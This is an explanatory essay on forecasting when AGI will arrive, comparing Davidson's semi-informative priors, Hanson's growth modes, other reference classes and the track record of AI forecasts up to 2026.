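Davidson combined these figures by judgment. He favored values of *f* between 1/1,000 and 1/100 and picked 1/300 as his best guess, but thought others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Reviewers suggested other classes, such as hard business problems and ancient ambitions like immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. Another suggestion was to measure the gap between an idea and its realization, such as the gap between Charles Babbage's designs for a computer and Alan Turing's work. Davidson wasn't sure what values of *f* these would give. He used the four classes from which he could extract a number, which is a practical reason for choosing them but little evidence that they match AGI well.

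The table shows what several values of *f* imply, with one virtual success and a start in 1956.

| *f* | AGI within the first 100 years of research | AGI in 2021–2036, after 64 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% |

The forecast varies sixfold across Davidson's preferred range for *f*, while the 64 years of failure change it much less. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of producing AGI in a 16-year period is 4.2 percent after those failures and would be 5.1 percent without them. On this model, decades of failure are therefore weak evidence that AGI is far off, though people sometimes cite them as proof. A forecast of 1 or 2 percent has to come mostly from having expected, before the work began, that AGI would take many centuries.

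### Counting researchers and computing power

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should probably count for more than a year in which a few dozen do. In a second version of the model, Davidson therefore defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total research ever done on AI, measured in years of work. He used percentages because he was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required, and because research tends to have diminishing returns.

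He assumed that his original *f* suited a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research since 1930. The number of AI papers had been growing at about 11 percent. At that rate, one year contains as many trials as about 2.5 ordinary years, so the 64 years of failure count as 159 and the next 16 years as 40. The forecast becomes

40 / (159 + 40 + 299) = 8 percent,

twice the figure for calendar years.

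In a third version, a trial was a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone had used to train a single AI system. Davidson therefore had to convert computation into an equivalent amount of research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. The total amount of AI research had roughly doubled in that period, so Davidson counted five doublings of computation as one doubling of research. At that rate, a 23 percent increase in computation counts as one ordinary year.

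The forecast then depends on future spending. GPT-3's training run cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected computation to become a hundred times cheaper by 2036 and considered two levels of top spending on a single run. At $100 million, the largest run would use about two thousand times as much computation as GPT-3's, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7 percent. At $100 billion, it would use about two million times as much, and the chance would be 13 percent.

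Davidson also tried three versions based on biology. In the first, he assumed an even chance of AGI by the time a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in 30 years. In the second, he used the computation done by all nervous systems over the course of evolution, and began counting failures only once computers were powerful enough. In the third, he spread the odds evenly over the orders of magnitude between the computation needed to test a brain-sized program and the computation done by evolution. These gave about 12, 17 and 22 percent, and his overall estimate based on computation was 15 percent. He acknowledged that the biological versions departed from the spirit of the exercise. They rely on a theory of what intelligence requires, so the highest figures depend most on an inside view.

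For the final forecast, he gave 30 percent of the weight to each way of counting and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible:

0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 percent.

The full calculation also reduces the weight on versions under which AGI should probably have arrived already. Davidson set the weights by intuition. The calculation gave 7.5 percent, which he rounded to 8, with a range from 1 to 18 percent under other assumptions he found plausible. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the same distribution reaches 10 percent around 2044 and 50 percent only after 2100. Since the reference classes alone gave 4 percent, about half of the 8 percent comes from counting something other than years.

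### When the counting starts

As with a trend, the forecast depends on which years are included, here because each included year without AGI counts as a failure. With *f* at 1/100, the chance of AGI in 2021–2036 is 9 percent if the count starts in 1956. It rises to 12 percent if the count starts in 2000, when a billion dollars would first have bought roughly the computing power of a brain, and falls to 3 percent if it starts in 1650, when philosophers were beginning to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols. Someone could even argue that people have always tried to automate their work and start the count in 5000 BCE, which gives 0.2 percent.

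Davidson replied to the last proposal that a year in the Bronze Age should count for less than a year now. When he weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast rose to between 4 and 5 percent. The correction is sensible, but it relies on a view about what causes inventions.

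### Progress that doesn't count

In the calendar-year version, the only news that can change the forecast is whether AGI has arrived. The forecast would be the same if AI had not improved since GPT-3 in 2020, even though AI systems can now, on METR's measure, complete tasks that take a person a working week.

By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failed years, with ten left until the end of 2036. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI in those ten years is

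10 / (70 + 10 + 299) = 2.6 percent.

The probability of AGI between 2027 and 2036 is 12 percent for *f* = 1/2, 5.6 percent for 1/100 and 0.9 percent for 1/1,000. Each figure is about ten sixteenths of the one for 2021–2036, because ten years remain instead of 16. The six more years without AGI hardly matter. For the 16 years from 2027 to 2042, *f* = 1/300 gives 4.2 percent, the same to one decimal place as for 2021–2036.

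Davidson knew that the model left out this kind of evidence, and offered its result as a starting point for people to revise. In 2021 he thought that the state of AI might rule out AGI within five years, and calculated that his central forecast for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0 to 4.6 percent if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. It didn't, so the forecast has roughly halved over a period in which most people who follow AI came to expect AGI sooner. Even Erdil, who argued for slower progress in the debate with Kokotajlo, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. Nearly all of the gap between his forecast and the model's must come from evidence that the model excludes.

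Davidson also said that a prior of this kind isn't useful when more direct evidence is good enough. Nobody needs one to predict the release of the next iPhone if Apple has announced the date. No evidence about AGI is that good, but measurements of AI ability are far better than they were in 2021, and a forecast made without them is now harder to defend.

### Reviewers' objections and Davidson's replies

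Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the study, called it the most serious attempt of its kind he had seen, but wouldn't have bet money on the conclusions. He objected to summarizing so much uncertainty in a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50 percent chance of heads, although we know much more about the first. Halpern would instead use several weighted probability models and choose the action that risks the least regret.

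Davidson replied that averaging the models is fine for someone who wants the highest expected benefit, but gave an example in which someone who wants to limit regret would choose differently. Suppose that one of five equally weighted models predicts that AGI is near and the other four predict that it is far away. Investing in safety research has a value of 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while doing nothing has a value of 1 either way. Investing has an expected value of 0.6, so doing nothing has the higher expected benefit. But doing nothing could turn out 2 points worse than investing, while investing could turn out at most 1 point worse than doing nothing, so someone who wants to limit regret will invest. For that person, whether the average probability is 4 or 8 percent may not matter much.

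Halpern's other main concern was that AGI may need several breakthroughs in sequence, so the chance of success would change from year to year. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several independent parts. He kept the chance of AGI within a century at 25 percent and found that the forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two parts and 6.9 percent with a hundred. Requiring more parts makes success less likely in the early decades, so more of the 25 percent falls in later ones.

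This shows that the coin-toss assumption matters less than one might expect, but only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many parts are left. Suppose we knew that three independent parts were still missing after 64 years of work on each. Even with Laplace's generous *f* for every part, the chance of finishing all three by 2036 would be 20 percent cubed, or 0.8 percent. To find out how many parts are missing, a forecaster has to look at what AI can and can't do, which the method rules out.

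One reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong copy of Epoch AI's explainer, called the approach "useless" because a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. That seems too harsh, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is another way of expressing a 25 percent chance of success within a century, and people can debate that chance without imagining what might have happened in 1957.

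Another objection is that the same method would give a respectable probability to the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answered that no serious scientific field is pursuing these, that people have sought them for much longer, and that they are more likely to be impossible, so every input would be less favorable. The reply is convincing, but it shows how much the result depends on judgments made before any calculation. Robin Hanson, who reviewed a draft, began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting papers that state their assumptions up front with papers that scatter them throughout. Davidson is open in his summary about the importance of *f*, but the growth rates and exchange rates that double the forecast are harder to find.

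### A record with no successes

Nobody has ever built AGI, so its base rate across past years of AI research is zero, but that doesn't mean the chance next year is zero. Every invention has a base rate of zero until somebody makes it work. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on that rate alone would have ruled out powered flight in 1903, the year the Wright brothers achieved it.

A record of failures justifies lowering the forecast, but not to zero, because for any *f* above zero, 1/(*n* + 1/*f*) shrinks as failures accumulate but never reaches zero. With *f* at 1/300, even a thousand failed years would leave a chance of 1 in 1,300 for the next year and about 1.2 percent for the next 16. A forecaster could get zero only by setting *f* to zero before the first trial, and then no progress short of AGI itself could change the forecast. One standard prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane,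 comes close to this mistake. As Davidson notes, it would have made a forecaster certain after a single year without AGI that AGI would never come. The same reasoning applies to any class with no successes, including a long list of failed prophecies.

A record of failure is stronger evidence against high forecasts than against low ones. After 64 failed years, the calendar-year version gives at most a 20 percent chance of success in the next 16, whatever the value of *f*, because *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1) can't exceed 16/80. How far below 20 percent the forecast should be depends on *f*, which has to be chosen on grounds other than the failures.

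## Disputes over which class advanced AI belongs to

People who argue about the future of AI have placed it in at least four reference classes. Robin Hanson compares it with farming and industry, each of which brought much faster economic growth. A LessWrong user called taw grouped the belief that it is coming with failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky, who dislikes choosing a reference class for AI at all, suggested the origin of life and the appearance of human designers. More recently, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have compared AI with electricity and the internet.

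| Class | Members | Forecast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth modes (Hanson) | Farming and industry, and sometimes earlier changes such as the growth of animal brains | A jump to an economy that doubles within weeks, perhaps within a century |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world (taw) | Prophecies of salvation or doom | No new world |
| New ways of producing complex designs (Yudkowsky) | The origin of life and human design | Far more change than cautious forecasters expect, with no date |
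| General-purpose technologies (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Electricity and the internet | Transformative effects spread over decades |

### Hanson's growth modes

In Hanson's account, a growth mode is a long period in which the economy, or an earlier equivalent, doubles at a roughly fixed interval. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted such periods to estimates of world output over two million years. He added an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, because a human economy couldn't begin without them. His preferred model gives these figures:

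| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth | 550 million BCE | 34 million years | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 4856 BCE | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 2020 CE | 6.3 years | 144 times | at least 9.2 |

To forecast the next growth mode, Hanson assumed that its speed-up would resemble one of the earlier ones. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the earlier speed-ups of 144, 152 and 246 gives new doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. To date the transition, he assumed that industry would last for about as many doublings as an earlier mode. The transition should then have come in 1976 or 1996 if industry matched hunting or farming, and would come in 2072 if it matched brain growth.

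Hanson called the estimate of the doubling time "remarkably precise", but the precision depends on his choice of curve. He also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. It splits the move to industry into two smaller steps, one around 1730 and another around 1903. If the next speed-up resembles one of the steps in this model, the new doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. When Hanson fitted both models to data up to 1900, the simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred one predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. Hanson's comparison of the two models supports Yudkowsky's complaint that such forecasts are more specific than anyone's knowledge allows.

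The preferred model also fits recent growth poorly. In the model, the transition to industry is so gradual that industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020. Growth at that point should be halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5 percent a year, but actual growth has been closer to 3 percent.

Hanson's popular article *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, uses rounder numbers. Hanson writes that the past two transitions sped up growth by 60 to 250 times and that the economy now doubles about every 15 years. He concludes that after a similar speedup the economy would soon double every week to month, although dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

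These figures measure only economic growth. Hanson connects them to AI with a separate argument, which is sensible but is an inside view. An improvement in a single industry can't speed up the whole economy much, because each industry is a small part of it. Human labor is needed almost everywhere, and about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so machines that could replace workers are the most likely cause of another jump in growth.

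*Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008) uses the same class to answer a different question, whether one AI project could suddenly take over the world. Early adopters seem to have gained less over their rivals with each transition. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but didn't get far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. Hanson therefore expected only moderate inequality next time. A reader objected that rivals could easily copy farming and industrial methods, while the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server. The objection is strong because the forecast assumes that ideas will leak out as they did before.

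Hanson has been open about how little data he has. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the figures for animals, foragers and early farmers "pretty poor", and in the abstract of a later version of his paper he says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He has also used other reference classes. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put AI at least a century away, partly because most past innovation consisted of many small steps, which made a sudden arrival without much warning unlikely.

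### How often growth has changed

In *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an essay for the forecasting site Metaculus, Erdil used Hanson's class to estimate the probability of another transition. He left out brain growth and counted two transitions, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Foraging lasted 8.9 doublings of world output, farming lasted 7.5, and industry had lasted about 10 so far. He estimated the chance of a transition at around 10 percent per doubling, which makes the median wait about seven doublings, or 140 years at 20 years per doubling.

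Two transitions are too few to establish the rate, so Erdil also ran a calculation that treats the rate as unknown. Under his assumptions,

chance of a transition within *d* doublings = 1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + *d*))²,

where 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed and the exponent is the number of transitions. The chance within two doublings, or about 40 years, is 14 percent. The median wait rises to about eleven doublings, because the true rate might be much lower than 10 percent.

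A 14 percent chance means odds of about 1 to 6. To reach even odds, a forecaster would need evidence that is six times more probable if a transition is less than two doublings away than if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 6. When Erdil wrote the essay, he thought AI progress fell far short of this. His view has since changed considerably. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, he said he expected AI that could fully replace a remote worker around 2045, and his median date for full automation is now 2040. That is less than one doubling away, so if full automation brought on a growth transition, the formula would give the transition only about a 5 percent chance of happening by then. Raising 5 percent to 50 requires a likelihood ratio of 19.

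The class also contains only two transitions. If historians decided that the move to industry was a gradual acceleration, as Roodman's smooth curve implies, only one would remain.

### Prophecies of a new world

In 2010 taw argued for dismissing belief in the Singularity, an abrupt transformation caused by machines smarter than humans. According to *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010), taw classed this belief among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and gave that class a success rate of 0 percent.

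Nobody had counted the members of this class, and it isn't obvious what would count as a success. Farming and industry both created what earlier people would surely have called a new world, but they might not count, because the class contains beliefs and few people saw either change coming. Correct predictions also tend to drop out of such a class, because only the failed ones still look like prophecy. Someone who predicted in 1900 that ordinary people would fly across oceans now looks like someone who was right about aircraft.

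Even an accurate count of zero wouldn't justify a forecast of zero probability, just as the lack of any powered flights by 1902 didn't justify ruling them out. But taw's comparison is a reasonable warning about forecasters' motives. People are drawn to stories of salvation and doom, and anyone who expects AGI mainly because the story appeals to them should trust that expectation less. The warning has much less force against a forecast based on measurements, such as METR's record of the tasks that AI can complete.

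### The origin of life and human design

Yudkowsky offered his own reference class partly to show how easy it was to produce one. If he had to choose, he wrote, he would group self-improving AI with two earlier changes in how complex designs come about: the origin of life, which started evolution by natural selection, and the appearance of human designers. He would conclude from this class that people who expect things to continue much as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

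A comparison of speeds makes the class more plausible. Yudkowsky estimates that a mutation that improves fitness by 3 percent needs about 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. Before life began, complex designs appeared far more slowly than they did through evolution. A graph of how quickly complex designs appeared over the Earth's history would therefore have two sharp jumps, and an AI that could redesign itself might cause a third.

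This class yields the vaguest forecast of the four. It has two members, billions of years apart, and gives no date for AGI and no doubling time for what follows. It also applies only if AI would be a new kind of designer, and much of the dispute is about whether it would be.

### Electricity and the internet

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor class AI with general-purpose technologies, which people use throughout the economy, and argue against treating it as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that it doesn't mean predictable either. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* forecast that AI's transformative effects will unfold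 "over decades".

Historians of technology have found some support for this in how people use AI now. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, describes people as adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. This evidence about current systems does little to decide between the two forecasts, because someone who expects a sharp break once AI can automate research could also expect ordinary adoption until then.

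Critics mostly object that earlier technologies each took over a limited range of tasks. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the debate depends entirely on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. theahura expects it will, because a company that wants to automate a task can pay people to record themselves doing it, then train a model on the recordings. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, accepts that jobs may change slowly but argues that AI might alter what it means to be human more than any earlier invention.

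In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) has since said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. This narrows the dispute, because Hanson and Yudkowsky could agree that electricity is a good guide until that happens. Narayanan still disagrees with them about what would follow, arguing that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But whether electricity remains the right comparison in the 2030s now depends mainly on how far AI can automate AI research, which can't be determined from the history of electricity.

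### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis." One side proposes a class, the other responds with one that favors its own conclusion, and neither has a reason to stop. In *The Weak Inside View*, he had already said he didn't know how to take his disagreement with Hanson any further, since Hanson kept extending the same graph.

In 2010 he pointed out that any outcome would seem to prove somebody's class right. If a single AI rapidly improved itself, people would say it had resembled the origin of life rather than the invention of agriculture. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had resembled the invention of agriculture instead. If nothing happened, they would say the excitement had resembled the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. In each case, people would be judging similarity by the outcome, which nobody could have observed beforehand.

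An outcome can favor one class over another if people wrote down probabilities in advance. Suppose a forecaster using growth modes had given a worldwide economic speed-up a 60 percent chance this century, and one using prophecies had given it 5 percent. If the speed-up happened, it would favor growth modes by 12 to 1. But by then nobody would need a forecast of the first AGI, and there might be no similar event left to predict.

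Hanson replied in the comments to Yudkowsky's post that inside and outside views differ in degree. He said an outside view relies on features that are easy to observe and widely known to be useful, while an inside view relies on hidden features and longer chains of inference. As in 2008, he wanted people to judge Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", by their track records. Yudkowsky preferred to drop the labels, list the facts about each past event and ask what they imply about AI. He thought that facts about the spread of farming would then seem to imply very little.

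Both proposals would improve the argument, though neither is sure to end it, because disputes over reference classes easily restart. In a discussion of meeting aliens, one person thought the obvious class was past contacts between peoples. A commenter asked why the obvious outside view wasn't the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advanced, which would imply very friendly aliens.

Yudkowsky later suggested that when everyone finds a different class "obvious", the new case is probably too different from all of them. Such disagreement is a useful warning sign, but people also disagree about classes when they have something to gain. The lawyers in Cheng's cancer case would choose different comparison groups even if excellent data existed. Yudkowsky would rather compare causal explanations, because he can break them into parts and check each part against evidence. He concedes that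 people also disagree about these explanations, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

### A class of unprecedented predictions

Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated this before, on a mailing list in October 2005. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past situation was similar enough to allow an outside view of when AI would arrive, so anyone who gave a date could not use one to support it. An outside view, he said, needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated draws from one barrel.

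Hanson answered that useful comparisons don't need such strict conditions, and proposed a class made up of predictions of events that the predictor said were unlike anything else. Researchers could see how many of the events happened and how long they took, then refine the estimate with a regression, which measures how each feature of a prediction is related to its success.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson already had a good idea of the answer when choosing the reference class. He asked why Hanson had not used all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in "N". No catalog of such cases exists, so researchers would have to decide for themselves what belongs, and someone who expects failures would more easily remember failed predictions. For Yudkowsky, a real outside view is one a person can look up in a statistical paper or get from an expert who knows how the last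 dozen attempts went.

Researchers could avoid much of this bias with a fixed procedure. They might first define an "unprecedented" prediction, then read every issue of a few newspapers and science magazines from 1900 to 1960. One group would pick out the predictions without looking up what happened, and another would judge whether they came true. Other researchers could repeat the work with different magazines. This would take months of labor but no new method, so Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about the basic count.

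The regression is much less promising. If the search found 200 predictions and 10 came true, the success rate would be 5 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 9 percent, which is precise enough to be useful. But a regression needs about ten successes for each feature, by a common rule of thumb, so 10 successes would support only one feature. The researchers would want several, such as whether a scientific field was working on the goal and whether anyone was measuring progress toward it. The 200 predictions also wouldn't be independent. If 40 of them were about flying machines, those 40 would mostly succeed or fail together.

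Timing would be even harder to estimate, since some of the predicted events may yet happen. Statisticians have methods for such incomplete records, but with only ten successes, these would give a very wide range of dates. The result would also be a success rate for people who call something unprecedented. Because most of them had no working prototype, that rate would have been a reasonable starting point for forecasting AGI in 1956 but would be a much poorer one now.

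### Tests for a good class

A new case passes Yudkowsky's similarity test only if it differs from the members of the class no more than they differ from one another. A student's next assignment passes easily because it is much like the last few.

Whether AI belongs in a class with farming and industry, judged by whether it differs from them more than they differ from each other, depends on which features are compared. Farming and industry differ greatly in their tools, products and forms of organization, and AI may differ no more from either. But human brains did the thinking in both, and AI differs from both in this respect. The test also favors loose classes. If the printing press and the origin of life are added, the class becomes so varied that almost anything fits, but its members have too little in common to support a forecast.

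Similarity is also a matter of degree, so a strict cut-off would waste information. Forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments had to choose comparison classes for wars and elections that were never exact repeats of earlier ones, and training that included advice on choosing them was still associated with better scores. It seems better to give a class less weight the less the new case resembles its members, as partial pooling gives limited weight to a wide class. AI differs enough from all four classes that none should get much weight alone.

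Another test is whether someone fixed the class before knowing what it would imply. taw's class fails because its success rate of zero is the reason for choosing it. Yudkowsky's also fails, as he more or less admits. Hanson's does a little better because, although he knew the history of growth when he defined his modes, he published the model long before today's AI systems existed and tested it on data he had held back. Nobody can now choose a class for AGI without knowing the history, so the closest substitute is to have people who don't know what the forecast is for decide which cases belong.

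Small, reasonable changes to the boundary of a good class should also leave the forecast roughly the same. taw's class fails this test badly. If we replace "beliefs in coming of a new world" with "predictions that a technology will transform society", the success rate is no longer zero. Hanson's dates also fail, because dropping brain growth changes the next transition from 2072 to overdue. A reader of *The Weak Inside View* thought that a closer look would turn up many more than four such shifts, beginning with multicellular life. In every version of Hanson's model, though, the next transition still brings much faster growth, since even the slowest of his doubling times, four years, means growth of about 19 percent a year. Adding computers or railways to the class of general-purpose technologies would probably still give a forecast of decades.

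The strictest requirement is that the members share a cause that will also operate in the new case. Students' assignments run late for much the same reasons each time. Electricity and the internet spread slowly in part because people and organizations had to change how they worked, and this will slow AI too, unless AI can do a large share of the adapting itself. taw's prophecies may all come from human hopes and fears, but these would explain why people believe in new worlds, not whether one arrives. Hanson suggests that each growth mode became possible only once the economy had reached a certain size or density. If so, further growth could lead to another, but the idea is hard to check with so few transitions.

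Yudkowsky makes a related point about growth curves. Some things in history grew exponentially, some faster and some slower, each because of its own causes. He objects to picking the curve one likes and counting how often it occurred, because the curves aren't random draws. The records don't contradict one another, and a good theory should explain them all. Requiring a shared cause is therefore the most informative of the tests. It also relies most on an inside view, and a forecaster who knew what made growth speed up in the past would hardly need the reference class.

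### A record nobody could keep

Some of the prophecies in taw's class predict the end of humanity, and their record is biased because no human could have survived to write down a success. In a hypothetical case with two groups of 1,000 inhabited planets, each planet in the first group has a 20 percent chance of losing its people in any century, and each planet in the second has a 0.1 percent chance. After ten centuries, about 107 planets in the first group and 990 in the second would still have people. The survivors in both groups would have the same historical record, with many predictions of extinction and none that came true.

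The survivors could still reason that they probably live on a safe planet, since about nine in ten of them do. Philosophers disagree about whether people on a single planet, with no others to compare it with, may reason this way. Either way, a perfect record of survival is weaker evidence than an ordinary count of failed predictions, because survivors could not have observed any other record. People can get better evidence from events that leave witnesses, such as near misses and the extinction of other species.

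This defect doesn't affect the rest of the class, because many people lived to see that prophecies of a paradise, a second coming or the fall of a government were wrong. The defect also gives no reason to expect AI to cause extinction.

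## How forecasts of AI progress from past patterns have fared

The famous AI forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s greatly overestimated progress, as did many promises about self-driving cars. Since about 2021, careful forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who usually start from base rates, have been among the furthest off.

### The tournament of 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the organizers' scores for the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave for four results that AI systems had achieved by 2025.

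| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these results a probability of 9.7 percent and AI experts 24.6 percent. No AI had come close to a gold medal in 2022, so a forecaster who relied on how often such things had happened would have started with a very low probability.

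The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. So we can't correct these groups' forecasts by assuming that they generally underestimate technological progress.

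Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual members of both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-changing quantities. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been much too low.

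In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. They also found that disagreement among the experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest.

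The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters expected it in 2047. The median expert also expected the longest tasks that AI could do with 80 percent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours, already close to that forecast.

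### A bet on the Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, both had developed views on how AI progresses and had also made forecasts about the Olympiad. In November 2021 they looked for a disagreement that would be settled within a few years. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent, that an AI built before the contest would win gold under exam conditions in one of the years from 2022 to 2025.

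Christiano thought the hardest Olympiad problems were far beyond machines, and put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in any of the four contests at 4 percent. He raised his estimate for a gold medal to 8 percent after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and a computer can solve some types, including most geometry, by brute calculation. With four contests to try, an AI might get a set of problems that suited it.

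Yudkowsky spent less time on his number. Metaculus forecasters gave about 8 percent, which he thought was too low, so he doubled it. He thought somebody might find a technique that improved AI's ability to write proofs as much as combining neural networks with search had improved its ability to play Go. That could lead to a run of startling results in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024.

An OpenAI model reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked through two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI credited general methods rather than a system built for the contest. A Google DeepMind model also reached the gold standard, with 35 of 42 points. Neither model solved the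 sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's 4 percent forecast on that problem held up.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favors him by 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, that would have favored Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1. Both had thought a gold medal unlikely, and even Yudkowsky gave odds of about five to one against it.

The result is weak evidence that reasoning about mechanisms works better than extending trends, because there was almost no trend to extend. Christiano had said so in advance, writing that "we have ~no trend to extrapolate". Few people had worked on automated proofs, so his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields hardly applied. Yudkowsky's idea that a new technique could bring a sudden jump fits the result somewhat better, since models trained to reason at length were new. But his forecast didn't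 name that technique, and a forecaster who distrusted his own knowledge of the field might also have said 16 percent. Christiano had written that losing would suggest his error bars were too narrow, which seems the right lesson.

### Forecasts that came too early

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted that the problem of creating AI would be largely solved within a generation.

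These forecasts were mostly inside views. Simon and Newell had just written a program that proved theorems from a logic textbook, and they expected the same approach to solve much harder problems. An outside view might have helped them, because comparing their project with other ambitious inventions would have suggested decades of work.

Forecasts of self-driving cars failed for a different reason. In 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he expected a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27 percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Driverless taxis worked by then, but companies still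 had to build the cars and get permission city by city. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed there, expects 2.2 percent in 2027, which would continue the yearly doubling of that share. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects 7.3 percent.

The best-known study of such failures is *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), for which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they wrote, whatever the decade. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and predictions that had already failed looked much like current ones. This is good evidence that an expert's date alone tells us little about when human-level AI will arrive. It isn't evidence that human-level AI is far away, because uninformative forecasts don't support a late date any more than an early one.

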